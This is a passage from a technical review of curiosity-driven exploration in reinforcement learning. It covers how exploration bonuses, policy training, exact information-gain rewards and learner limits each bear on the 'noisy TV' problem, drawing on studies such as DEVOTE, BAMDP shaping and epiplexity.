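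The bonuses also produced higher scores in Montezuma's Revenge than their inventors had reported. Taïga and colleagues attribute this mostly to the stronger agent. *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), a later version of the study, suggests that changes in architecture may explain recent progress on the game better than improved exploration does.

This is strong evidence that the policy learner matters, and that researchers can easily credit a bonus with gains that come from elsewhere. The evidence about noise is weaker, because although sticky actions added some noise to the games, Taïga and colleagues did not compare versions with and without a noise source. Their test of random network distillation also left out other techniques from the original system that were critical to its final score.

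### Bonuses that cannot outweigh the task for ever

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell offer a way to keep a bonus from changing which policy is best. They treat everything the agent has experienced as part of its state, and call the result a Bayes-adaptive decision process. A bonus that fades with experience is then a fixed function of that larger state, much as in SOFE.

They divide the value of such a state into the value of opportunity, which comes from where the agent is, and the value of information, which comes from what it has learned. Information has value only if it can help the agent earn more task reward, so watching a television may teach the agent something and still have no value of information.

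Their remedy extends an older technique, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over an endless run that starts at s₀, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … = −φ(s₀)

provided that φ is bounded. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so a high potential at the television gives it no reason to stay there.

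Lidayan and colleagues let the potential φ depend on the agent's whole history, so that it can reward learning. They prove that if φ is bounded and never decreases, the best policy for the combined reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. A bounded φ can rise by only a limited amount, so the advantage it can still give one policy over another eventually becomes negligible.

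In one test, an agent faced 100 levers, and only one gave a reward. A potential equal to the number of different levers tried made the agent explore more, and it still settled on the right lever. A bonus for varied choices made it alternate between the right lever and others.

They also show how to rewrite a prediction-error reward in this form, using two parts. The first gives each state a potential based on the error of a model that stays fixed during an episode. The second uses the world model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions as its potential, and an agent cannot raise that accuracy indefinitely by watching static.

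The theorem says which policy is best, but training may not find it. Lidayan and colleagues demonstrate the gap in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. They trained PPO with three bonuses:

- **Current distance from the bottom.** The agent learned to avoid the goal and collect the bonus instead.
- **A potential equal to the current distance.** This left the best policy unchanged but didn't help the agent learn, possibly because rolling back brought negative rewards.
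- **A potential based on the greatest distance so far.** The agent learned to reach the goal sooner.

The first agent failed because its reward was wrong. But in Mountain Car, which has no noisy television, neither potential changed the optimal policy and only one helped the agent learn it, so the difference must come from training.

### How a reward that averages zero can still attract

Suppose that an agent in front of a television has ten actions, all with a true value of zero. The reward for each has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent has tried each action 25 times. The average of 25 rewards typically misses the true value by 1/√25, or 0.2. The largest of ten such averages lies about 1.54 of these typical errors above zero, so the best-looking action appears to be worth

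1.54 × 0.2 ≈ 0.31

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore expect a reward that doesn't exist. Even if the agent correctly estimates that a new corridor is worth 0.2, one of the ten worthless actions will have a higher estimate 82 per cent of the time.

The illusion fades if the agent keeps sampling. With 100 tries of each action the best one appears to be worth about 0.15, and with 2,500 tries about 0.03. But value learning can make it much larger in the meantime. Suppose that all ten actions leave the agent in front of the television, and that the algorithm keeps relearning from the same 25 stored rewards per action. It assumes that the agent can collect 0.31 at every future step, so its estimate V settles where

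V = 0.31 + 0.99V

which gives V = 31. The true value is zero.

This calculation applies to algorithms that assume the agent will always take the best-looking next action. PPO doesn't assume this, although chance successes still push its policy towards some actions. A standard protection is to choose the action with one half of the data and estimate its value with the other half, since luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second. Some algorithms instead keep two value estimates and use the lower.

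There is little direct evidence that this mechanism traps curious agents. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the reward at a television fluctuates around an average of about zero, yet the method explored more of the noisy mazes than its rivals did.

### DEVOTE and the loss of the ability to learn

In September 2026, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, presented the most detailed study of how policy training affects exploration. Their method, DEVOTE, estimates how much novelty an action will lead to over time, in four steps:

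1. A set of fixed random functions, the priors, gives every state and action a starting value.
2. A second network, the corrector, learns to cancel those values wherever the agent has data. What remains uncancelled is the novelty of a state and action.
3. A third network predicts the discounted sum of future novelty.
4. One policy explores, guided by the task value plus this novelty. A second policy learns the task alone.

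This view also gives a new account of random network distillation. Its predictor does the same job as the corrector, and its prediction error is the part left uncancelled. An ordinary value estimate then adds up the future errors. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore describe random network distillation as a simple form of optimistic value learning, in which the agent treats an action as promising because it may lead to something unfamiliar. On this account, the method's success depends on both the choice of random network and how the value estimate is trained.

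They tested different priors by varying a length scale ℓ, which sets how similar a prior's values are at nearby points. At a distance of 1, the correlation is 0.61 for ℓ = 1 and 0.99 for ℓ = 7.5. With a large ℓ, learning about one state also removes the novelty of its neighbours. The best ℓ was 1 in a simple spiral maze and 7.5 for a simulated running robot with 17 measurements in its state. In DeepSea the choice hardly mattered, because the agent received a separate code for every cell.

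The other main test concerned plasticity, a network's continued ability to learn. As the agent explores, the novelty moves elsewhere, and the networks have to keep adapting. DEVOTE preserves this ability with soft resets, which periodically mix a network's weights with new random ones:

new weights = (1 − λ) × current weights + λ × random weights

Diaz-Bone and colleagues varied λ in a U-shaped maze with no task reward. Without resets, a growing share of the exploration policy's neurons became almost inactive, and exploration eventually stalled. In one run, the agent stayed in the part of the maze it already knew, although the rest was unvisited. An agent with λ = 0.5 moved into the other corridor. Stronger resets increased coverage. However, inactive neurons don't fully explain the poor exploration, because a moderate reset nearly eliminated them and the agent still explored too little.

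The importance of each component varied by task. Removing the resets did the most harm in the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps shifting. For the running robot, the priors and the way novelty spread through the value estimates mattered more.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues also found that noise can distort value estimates. In ordinary training, one network must both learn the task reward and cancel the prior, so differences in the prior act like noise added to the reward. When a frozen policy controlled the running robot, this training overestimated future reward, most of all when the priors varied rapidly. DEVOTE avoids this by training the parts separately. The effect is related to the example of the ten actions but has a different cause, because a frozen policy can't produce an overestimate by choosing the luckiest action. The priors also differ from a television's changing picture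 in that they give the same value on every visit.

DEVOTE matched or beat every rival in the tests without task reward, but the researchers had chosen its length scale separately for each environment. All the methods used the same underlying policy learner, yet their coverage differed greatly, so the exploration signal matters. Random network distillation improved on that learner alone in DeepSea and with the running robot, but failed in the spiral maze.

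### Failures with and without a television

If policy training is at fault, exploration should sometimes fail even when there is no source of noise. This happened in the U-shaped maze, where the reward still pointed to unvisited places but the agent stopped following it.

But not every failure without a television supports this view, because the world model can fail first. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reports that an exploration bonus lowered an agent's score in the Atari game Q*bert. The world model couldn't adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game, so almost every state earned nearly the same bonus, which gave the policy learner little direction.

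It is harder to explain why removing a television restores performance. The agents that succeeded in the 2018 maze without a television used the same learning algorithm and also had shrinking and shifting rewards, so shifting rewards alone were evidently not enough to make training fail.

Adding the television introduced a lasting reward as well as more variance. For an agent rewarded for surprisal, the lasting reward is enough to explain the failure, because even a perfect planner would choose to watch. In the function-estimation experiment by Elmoznino and colleagues, training worked, but it made the policy better at pursuing the wrong reward.

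A sound curiosity reward does not stay high at a television, so an agent that still failed there would be failing for another reason, such as variance or a value estimate that has not caught up with the reward. When the reward is surprisal, policy training may also affect how long the agent stays at the television. Replacing the policy learner with a planner would show how much of the delay in the 2018 maze came from training.

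## Would a perfect measure of information be enough?

If the noisy TV problem is caused by poor estimates of information gain, an agent that measured its information gain exactly and planned perfectly to maximise it should explore well. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no finite set of a sequence model's predictions gives the exact value in every environment. A theorist can still assume the exact value is known and work out what the best policy would do.

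In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues asked this question about information gain and several other rewards. They considered only policies that maximise each reward exactly, so a bad result could not be due to a faulty estimate or broken training. For information gain, the answer depends on whether the agent discounts the future and on how much one trusts the agent's initial beliefs.

### An alarm that may never ring

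Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent makes one permanent choice:

- **Inspect.** The machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring. After that the display stays blank.
- **Play.** The agent never gets the report, but the display stays on. It shows a digit, which the agent sets with two buttons, and a colour, which is random with known, even odds.

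In both modes, every second observation after startup tells the agent whether the alarm is ringing. The display works like a television with a remote control, and the agent has nothing to learn about it, only about the alarm. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on.

Viteri and colleagues judge a policy by how well its records of actions and observations can replace those of other policies. To compare policies A and B, they try to convert A's records into the records B would have collected in the same world. The conversion may use random numbers, but it has to follow the same rule in every world, because the person doing it doesn't know which world is real. The error is the total variation distance between the converted records and B's real ones, which is the largest difference in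 any event's probability between the two. If the error is 0, the two are indistinguishable. The test scores the best conversion rule by its error in the world where it does worst.

A may collect data for any length of time, but the record to be reproduced has a fixed length. If A's records can reproduce B's to any desired accuracy, but B's can't reproduce A's, then A strictly dominates B. For a decision with a payoff between 0 and 1, using the converted record instead of the real one lowers the best expected payoff by at most the conversion error.

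An agent that inspected can reproduce the records of one that played. It follows the other agent's rule for pressing buttons, tosses coins to choose the colours, and copies its own observations of the alarm.

The reverse is impossible. Suppose the playing agent has listened for 1,000 steps and heard nothing. Its records are the same in a world where the alarm never rings and in one where it rings after step 1,000. Any conversion rule must therefore generate the report "it will ring" with the same probability q in both worlds. The report is wrong with probability q in the first world and 1 − q in the second, and at least one of these is one half or more. Listening for longer doesn't help, because there is always a world where the alarm rings later. A policy that inspects with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2.

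### Rewards that keep the display on

An agent rewarded for surprisal chooses to play rather than inspect, because at γ = 0.99 playing is worth about 53.7 bits and inspecting about 3.0. Nearly all of the difference comes from the random colours, each of which adds 1 bit of surprisal but no information.

Count bonuses have the same effect. In the version that Viteri and colleagues analyse, an agent earns 1/√(n + 1) for seeing a label that has already appeared n times. An inspecting agent sees the same blank label at almost every step and earns about 200 over 10,000 steps. An agent that keeps pressing one play button spreads its observations over three labels and earns about 340. For every finite horizon of at least 64 steps, the policies with the highest total all skip inspection. This may also be true of some shorter horizons, which the proof does not cover. With no time limit, every policy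 has an infinite total and an average of zero per step, so neither measure can separate good policies from bad ones.

Empowerment is a reward for the influence that an agent's actions have on its later observations. Suppose the agent fixes a sequence of n actions in advance and looks only at the observation after the last one. Its empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the sequence and that observation, over all ways of randomising the sequence. On the machine, empowerment is 1 bit when the last observation comes from an active display, because the agent can set the digit, and 0 once the agent has chosen inspection. The best policies therefore always play, for every n, whether the agent discounts its rewards or maximises their long-run average. The agent keeps the display on to control the digit, although it already knows what each button does. Noise does not cause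 this behaviour, because the random colour adds nothing to empowerment.

A reward for visiting a wide variety of states can also lead an agent away from evidence. Viteri and colleagues give an example with a starting state and two others. The agent can run a test, which moves it to one of the other two states depending on an unknown bit, or it can move to one of them at random. The bit is fixed, so the test always leads to the same state, and the random move gives more varied visits. Every policy that maximises the entropy of its visits makes the random move and learns nothing about the bit.

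The same difficulty can affect compression progress, a form of learning progress that rewards an agent when an update lets it describe its whole record more briefly. Suppose one of two buttons reveals an unknown bit about the world, and the other produces a meaningless random bit. Whichever bit the agent gets first then repeats forever. Swapping the buttons' roles doesn't change the probability of any record, so a compressor that doesn't know their roles can't favour the revealing button in both arrangements. Viteri and colleagues prove that in at least one arrangement, a policy with the highest total reward presses the random button. Other policies may tie with it, and the proof doesn't cover a compressor that knows which button reveals the bit about the world.

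These results have computer-checked proofs, but the proofs can't show that each formula matches the published reward it represents. Some of the formulas are simplified. For example, the count bonus uses four labels, while the original method used a learned model of images.

### Learning in stages

Information gain is one of several ways to measure how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. An agent could instead add up the absolute changes in the probabilities it gives to each possible world, or the squared changes. The Hellinger measure adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. With any of these four measures, the agent inspects the alarm machine at every discount factor below one.

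They disagree about a machine with four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One startup choice reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and never the fourth. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Squared change | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |
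| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |

The absolute change cannot exceed 2 in one step, because the probabilities add up to 1. Ruling out half of the possibilities gives a change of 1, so three such steps earn more than one jump to certainty. An agent rewarded this way learns three bits one at a time instead of all four at once. Viteri and colleagues prove that absolute change and Hellinger distance both give the three-step option more reward at every γ from 0.9 to 1.

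Information gain avoids this because, on average, it equals the fall in the agent's uncertainty. The expected total therefore depends only on how uncertain the agent is at the start and at the end. Expected squared changes add up in a similar way.

### Impatience and infinitely many worlds

On the alarm machine, an inspecting agent gains 1 bit of information at startup and, on average, another bit from the alarm. A playing agent gets both bits from the alarm, but later. At γ = 0.99, inspecting is worth 1.96 bits and playing 1.91, so the agent should inspect, as it should for every γ below one and every finite horizon. Without discounting or a time limit, every policy gains 2 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer inspection. However, a policy that skips inspection keeps an error of one half.

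Discounting helps in this case because inspection gives its answer immediately. Suppose instead that an agent must choose at startup between learning one bit immediately and learning both that bit and a second one after 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, the delayed pair is worth only 0.73 bits, so the agent takes the single bit and never learns the other. This world has only four possible configurations, and the agent measures its information gain perfectly, but discounting still leads it to make the worse choice.

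*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the total discount weight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a fraction of 1 per cent, the horizon is 459 steps. A bit of information gained later than that counts for less than a hundredth of a bit gained now.

Viteri and colleagues prove that, for an agent that doesn't discount, a policy that strictly dominates another always has a higher expected total information gain. The proof assumes that the number of possible worlds is finite and that the agent's prior gives each of them a positive probability. The same result holds for squared change.

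The theorem doesn't apply to the alarm machine, which has infinitely many possible worlds. The reproduction test requires a small error in every world, but even a large error in a very improbable world barely changes the average over the agent's beliefs. With finitely many worlds, the error in any one of them is at most the average error divided by the smallest prior probability, so if the average error goes to zero, the worst error does too. The theorem extends to some infinite classes if the prior has finite entropy and every sequence of worlds contains a subsequence that converges to a world in the class. The alarm machine fails the convergence condition because, as the alarm comes later and later, the worlds approach one in which the report indicates that an alarm will ring but it never does, and the class contains no such world.

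Anyone who trusts the agent's prior has little reason to worry about the tie. After ten silent checks of the alarm, the playing agent puts the probability that it will still ring at about 0.1 per cent. Its error of one half arises from worlds that it considered very unlikely from the start. Viteri and colleagues also prove that information gain ranks policies well on average. Suppose that A's records can reproduce B's on average over the prior, and that A gains g more information in total, measured in natural units. Then B's records can reproduce A's with an average error of at most

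√(g/2)

If B falls short by 0.01 bits, its average error is at most about 6 per cent.

The objection from impatience seems more serious than the tie, because it arises even with only four possible worlds and a correct prior. The tie matters mainly when the prior is wrong, for example if late alarms are common but the agent considers them almost impossible. A neural network could easily have a wrong prior, because its prior is a by-product of its design and training.

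### Knowledge-seeking agents

In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define an agent whose only goal is to gain as much information as possible about an unknown, partly random world. They prove that the agent doesn't treat noise as information, learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

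Their agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs over a countable set of candidate environments. In the case they emphasise, the set contains every random environment that a computer could simulate. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the prior for a similar set as 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. If one environment takes ten more bits to describe than another, it starts with about a thousandth of the other's probability.

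These results are compatible with the alarm example. As Viteri and colleagues explain, the 2013 theorem on prediction concerns what the agent can still do from the point it has reached, and it also requires certain conditions on the prior and the horizon. An agent that chose three bits in stages can correctly predict the result of everything it can still do, because none of those results depends on the fourth bit. The reproduction test also counts what the agent could have learned at startup but no longer can. This difference would matter much less in an environment where the agent can always go back and try another option.

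*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) compared such agents in a 10-by-10 grid. In random environments, the agent that sought information explored more effectively than two agents that sought entropy, which can get stuck on noise. Its lead was marginal when it considered only a narrow set of candidate environments, as it soon had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. With a broader set, it expected new areas to change its beliefs considerably, and its lead was much larger.

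No real computer can run the full version, which considers every environment a computer could simulate. Leike and Hutter prove that, for finite horizons, a program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on a nearly optimal policy, but nobody can tell when it has done so.

### A score based on the reproduction test

Viteri and colleagues propose another score based on the reproduction test. They list target records that together approximate everything an agent could collect from startup, and give each a positive weight so that the weights add up to 1. The score is 1 minus the sum of the weighted errors. Every strict improvement in exploration raises it, even with infinitely many worlds.

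No general method can calculate a perfect measure of information. For example, two worlds might differ in one hidden bit, and a policy might run a computer program in the background and reveal the bit only if the program stops. If the program ever stops, the policy eventually learns as much as one that reveals the bit at once, so it must get the same score. Otherwise, it gets the lower score of a policy that always waits. A method that could calculate the score of every such policy could also determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

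The same argument applies to undiscounted information gain. It does not apply to discounted information gain, because discoveries made late enough add almost nothing to the total. For the same reason, discounting can lead the agent to choose one bit of information early over two bits later.

Finite versions of the new score can be calculated, and Viteri and colleagues tried them on 22 small classes of four or eight worlds. They computed the best policies from the known rules, without learning. One version minimised the average error over all 128 deterministic three-step plans, and another minimised the largest error. The researchers then checked each three-step policy against the hardest of 32,768 four-step plans. The average-error version did better than squared change in 18 classes, tied in two and did worse in two.

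They also asked how much more collection would help. In each class they fixed six three-step policies, one from each method, as references. They then counted the classes in which a method's records could reproduce all six references with an error of at most 0.02:

| How the policy was chosen | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Most squared change | 1 | 6 | 10 |
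| Highest count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest average error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Smallest largest error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Information gain did better than the count bonus and random actions. At five steps, the two methods based on reproduction error did best, as expected, because this test measures almost exactly what they minimise. Viteri and colleagues designed the comparisons after looking at the cases and do not claim general superiority. In an earlier benchmark with ten classes and a different measure of success, an objective of this kind tied with squared change in five classes and lost to it in the other five.

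In these finite classes, a policy that exactly maximises information gain is never strictly dominated, so the methods differ mainly in which evidence they give up. For example, if an agent can read only one of two unknown bits and reads the first with probability s, its errors are (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second, so no reward can make both zero.

### Agents that have to learn

Unlike an ideal planner, a trained agent normally learns which startup choice is better by trying both, and by then it has already seen the inspection report. A fair test would change the unknown facts on every run, as Elmoznino and colleagues did with the secret codes in Mastermind. The agent could then learn how to investigate without learning the answer in advance.

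Even with an exact reward, the better choice may be hard to learn. On the alarm machine at γ = 0.99, inspecting is better by only about 0.05 bits, while the discounted information from a single run typically varies by about 1.3 bits. An agent that compared the two choices by their totals would need about 4,600 runs of each before the difference was twice its standard error. With surprisal as the reward, the wrong choice scores about 51 bits higher, a difference the agent would detect almost immediately.

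The four-bit machine would make a clearer test if the staged option also came with a random display. At γ = 0.99, the full answer is worth 4 bits of information and the staged answer is worth 2.97, so a competent learner should find the better choice. If agents trained on the exact gain chose the full answer but agents trained on an estimate chose the display, the estimate would be at fault. If agents trained on the exact gain also chose the display, but a planner with the same reward did not, policy training would be at fault.

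The choice between one bit now and two bits after 100 steps would test the reward itself. Even an agent that learned perfectly from an exact measure of information should take the single bit, unless its designers raised the discount factor γ above about 0.993.

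## Is randomness the cause, or anything the learner cannot predict?

Burda and colleagues warned that a poor learning algorithm, a limited model or a partial view of the environment can trap a curious agent just as true randomness can. If so, what counts as noise depends on the learner as well as the environment.

In a mild example from their large-scale study, agents whose world model predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment where the researchers compared types of features, although the agents had not got stuck on noise in these games. Burda and colleagues suggest that pixels are hard to model and that small, irrelevant details may account for most of the prediction error. Such details can make the reward a poor guide without being random, though this result doesn't show that they keep an agent in one place.

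### Three televisions

Suppose that three televisions each show a whole number from 0 to 65,535 at every step. In the long run, each of them shows every number equally often:

- **Static.** Chance alone picks each number.
- **A short rule.** The next number is a × (current number) + c, or the remainder after dividing this by 65,536. The constants a and c never change, but the agent doesn't know them. This is a linear congruential generator, a simple program whose output looks random.
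- **A film.** All 65,536 numbers appear once in a jumbled order, and then the film starts again.

The agent's world model is a neural network that receives the current number and gives a probability for each possible next one. In both the rule and the film, the current number determines the next one. But the order of the film takes about 954,000 bits to write down, and this network can store only 10,000, so it can memorise about 1 per cent of the film.

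An ideal learner would need very little data to work out the rule. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, count 16,384 values of a and 32,768 values of c that make such a generator show every number before it repeats. If all the combinations are equally likely, the constants contain 14 + 15 = 29 bits of information. Three successive numbers x₀, x₁ and x₂ reveal them, because subtraction removes c:

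x₂ − x₁ = a × (x₁ − x₀), up to a multiple of 65,536

With these constants the difference x₁ − x₀ is always odd, so only one value of a fits, and c follows from it.

The table shows what each reward gives the agent. The last row is for an ideal learner that knows which kind of television it is watching and has seen one number.

| Reward | Static | Short rule | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | About 16 bits per step, always | About 16 bits until the network finds the rule, then 0 | Close to 16 bits, always |
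| Ensemble disagreement | Positive at first, then near 0 | Positive at first, then near 0, with a possible rise if some networks find the rule early | Positive at first, then low |
| Learning progress | Small at first, then 0 on average | Small at first, then 0 until the breakthrough, which gives 16 bits in total | Small at first, then 0 on average |
| Exact information gain | 0 | 15 bits, then 14 bits, then 0 | Almost 16 bits at first, falling during the first showing, then 0 |

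At γ = 0.99, a constant surprisal of 16 bits per step gives a discounted return of 1,600 bits, whether it comes from the static or the film, so the film traps this network as effectively as true randomness does.

Rewarding learning progress avoids rewarding both errors from randomness and errors from a model that cannot fit the data. Burda and colleagues note this aim in their paper on random network distillation. Rewarding ensemble disagreement mostly avoids both problems too, because networks with the same limits all end up predicting nearly even odds, though networks that memorised different parts of the film would keep disagreeing a little.

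Exact information gain suits an ideal learner better than it suits this network. As a reward, it would keep the agent at the film for the whole first showing, although the network could retain only 1 per cent of what it saw. At the television with the short rule, the reward would stop after two steps, before the network had learned anything. The agent would have all the necessary data but would still need computation to learn from it. It could write down the three numbers and do that computation elsewhere.

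### Leaving before the breakthrough

The main objection to learning progress is that the agent leaves the short rule, which it could have learned. Until the network finds the rule, its predictions don't improve, so its learning progress is zero, as it is at the static. The cause is failed optimisation, one of the four sources of prediction error that Burda and colleagues list.

Even an agent that could predict a breakthrough might not wait for it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 16 bits of progress that arrive after 1,000 steps have a discounted value of only 16 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.0007 bits. To wait, the agent would need both foresight and a discount factor much closer to one.

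Neural networks do learn in this delayed way. Tao, Doshi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on sequences from many linear congruential generators (*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, 2025). The networks had to predict sequences with unfamiliar constants from the numbers shown so far. They soon learned to copy sequences that repeated within those numbers. They learned to predict sequences with longer cycles only later, which is also when they began to predict unfamiliar generators in the harder version of the task.

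Tao and Barkeshli used generators that also scramble their output. When a generator had about a million internal states or more, direct training made almost no progress in 75,000 steps of 512 sequences each, or more than 38 million sequences in total. An agent that followed learning progress would have had little reason to continue.

Some progress may be visible inside the network. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes small transformers that learn to add up the numbers in a moving window. Their errors stay level for a long time and then drop sharply, but their attention, which controls how much they use each earlier input, improves gradually before the drop. Rewarding such changes could keep an agent working on the task. But the agent would have to recognise the right changes without knowing the solution. The networks' outputs also became repetitive during the plateau,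 which does not look like progress.

Another option is to reward any change in the learner. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) compares ten intrinsic rewards on a mixture of noisy, drifting and learnable targets. Simple rewards for the amount of learning, such as the size of the weight changes, worked well if the learner could detect when it had finished learning. Weights may keep changing during a plateau, but they also keep changing at the static unless the learner slows its updates there. The learner would find it hard to distinguish the two cases because the errors look the same in both.

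There is little direct evidence that learning-progress agents give up too early, but designers have allowed for the problem. *Control What You Can* (2019) describes an agent motivated by improvement in its success rate. Its designers added a reward for surprise because early successes may be too rare to guide it. This reward helps the agent before its success rate starts to improve, but it could also attract the agent to noise. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, recommends avoiding goals that are "currently too hard", which is good advice only if the agent checks them again later.

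Leaving a hard television for an easier one can even be the quickest way to learn to predict the hard one. Tao and Barkeshli removed a long plateau in learning by taking a fifth of the training sequences from a generator with a quarter as many states. For the largest generators, they started with a network already trained on a smaller generator. Similarly, an agent with both televisions could follow its learning progress to the easy one, then return to the hard one better prepared. If it had only the hard television, it would still leave, but it would have nothing to prepare it for another attempt.

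### Information for a learner with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define what a learner with limited computation can extract from data. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X, and generate similar data, within a time limit T. Each program has a total cost in bits:

length of P + expected surprisal of X under P

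The best program, P*, has the lowest total. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure the learner can find. Its expected surprisal is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to the learner.

Suppose a program that predicts even odds takes 50 bits, and a program containing the short rule and its constants takes 200. Describing a record of 1,000 numbers takes 50 + 16,000 = 16,050 bits with the even-odds program. With the rule, it takes 200 bits plus 16 for the first number, or 216 in total. The rule gives the shorter description, so the epiplexity is 200 bits, the length of its program. For a record of only five numbers, the even-odds description is shorter, at 50 + 80 = 130 bits compared with 216, so the epiplexity is 50 bits.

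This definition limits the time it takes to run the program, but not the time it takes to find it. The short rule therefore counts as structure even while a network is stuck on a plateau. To estimate epiplexity in practice, however, Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and count the computation spent on training, so a rule that training fails to find would not contribute to the estimate.

Some deterministic sources have almost no structure that a practical learner could find. Cryptographers design generators that stretch a short secret seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from random bits. A million bits produced from a 128-bit seed have a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits, because the seed determines every bit. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an efficient learner, the time-bounded entropy of such a sequence is close to its full length, while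 its epiplexity stays close to a small constant. The result holds as seeds get longer, and it assumes that secure generators exist. An agent would be right to leave a television showing such a sequence.

Ordinary generators become unpredictable more gradually. Tao and Barkeshli found that their networks needed about ½√m numbers from a generator with m internal states to predict the next one with 90 per cent accuracy. That is 128 numbers for 65,536 states and 1,024 for about four million. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used software library, has 2^128 states. If the same relation held that far beyond the tested range, a network would need about 9 billion billion numbers.

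Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on cellular automata, in which a fixed rule updates each cell in a row based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. They learned rule 15 quickly, improved slowly on rule 54 throughout training, and made no progress on rule 30. All three rules are deterministic and equally short. An agent rewarded for surprisal would be drawn to rule 30, where these models learned nothing, while an agent rewarded for learning progress would favour rule 54.

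In another experiment, a transformer learned to predict eight updates of rule 30 almost perfectly. Whether rule 30 is noise therefore depends on how far ahead the learner has to predict.

A simple estimate of epiplexity adds up, over all the training data, the current surprisal minus the surprisal under the final model. This resembles the *Curiosity-Critic* reward, which is the current error minus the expected error after full training. But a plateau in learning inflates the estimate. A network that saw 10,000 numbers, at 16 bits of surprisal each, before finding the short rule would score 160,000 bits, although the rule's constants contain only 29 bits. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, which trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. A plateau should contribute little to this total, because both networks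 predict even odds during it.

An agent on a plateau cannot use either estimate to decide whether to stay, because the breakthrough has not yet happened. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity for choosing training data, not as a reward for exploration, and they stress that it measures the amount of structure, whether or not that structure is useful.

### Random outcomes that matter to the task

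An agent can also be wrong to ignore a truly random source. Suppose one slot machine pays out 50 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and the agent has to find the better one without knowing the odds. It would need to play each machine about 200 times before the difference was twice its standard error.

The earlier formula for a television with K pictures gives an information gain of about 0.72/n bits after n tries for a source with two outcomes. After 72 tries, the gain is 0.01 bits, while the surprisal is still about 1 bit. If the agent subtracts an estimate of the noise that is 1 per cent too high, its reward then becomes negative, long before it can reliably tell which machine is better. Features that leave out the payouts because they are random would be worse, since the agent could not learn the odds at all.

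Furutanpey and Dustdar reduce their penalty for noise when the agent expects to reach something learnable within a few steps. The agent is therefore penalized less for passing through noisy places on the way to new ones, but in a familiar room containing only the two machines, the penalty would apply almost in full.

Random processes can have a good deal of learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on sequences made from eight symbols, in which the current symbol set the odds for the next. They gave the networks some of the odds, and the networks had to estimate the rest from the sequence. Epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure, was higher in this case than when the networks received all of the odds or none.

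Sometimes an agent needs to know a random outcome to complete its task. Suppose a door has a new random four-digit code every morning, shown on a nearby screen. Once the agent has learned that the codes are random, seeing another one gives it no information about the environment's rules, but it still has to look at the screen to open the door. A sound curiosity reward gives it no incentive to look, so the incentive has to come from the task reward.

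### Does the division belong to the world or to the model?

Some researchers treat the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as real and usable. *Position* (2025) describes one definition in which uncertainty is aleatoric only if it would remain even for the best possible predictor. Under this definition, the film has no aleatoric uncertainty, and all of the agent's prediction errors are epistemic, even those caused by the size of its network. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) also treats the distinction as central, though it acknowledges doubts about whether the two kinds separate cleanly in large models.

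This definition still depends on what the predictor can see. Suppose a different film repeats this sequence of screens: black, black, white, white. Anyone who sees only the current screen can do no better than even odds on the next. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty at every step, which is irreducible for them, but anyone who also remembers the previous screen can predict the next one perfectly.

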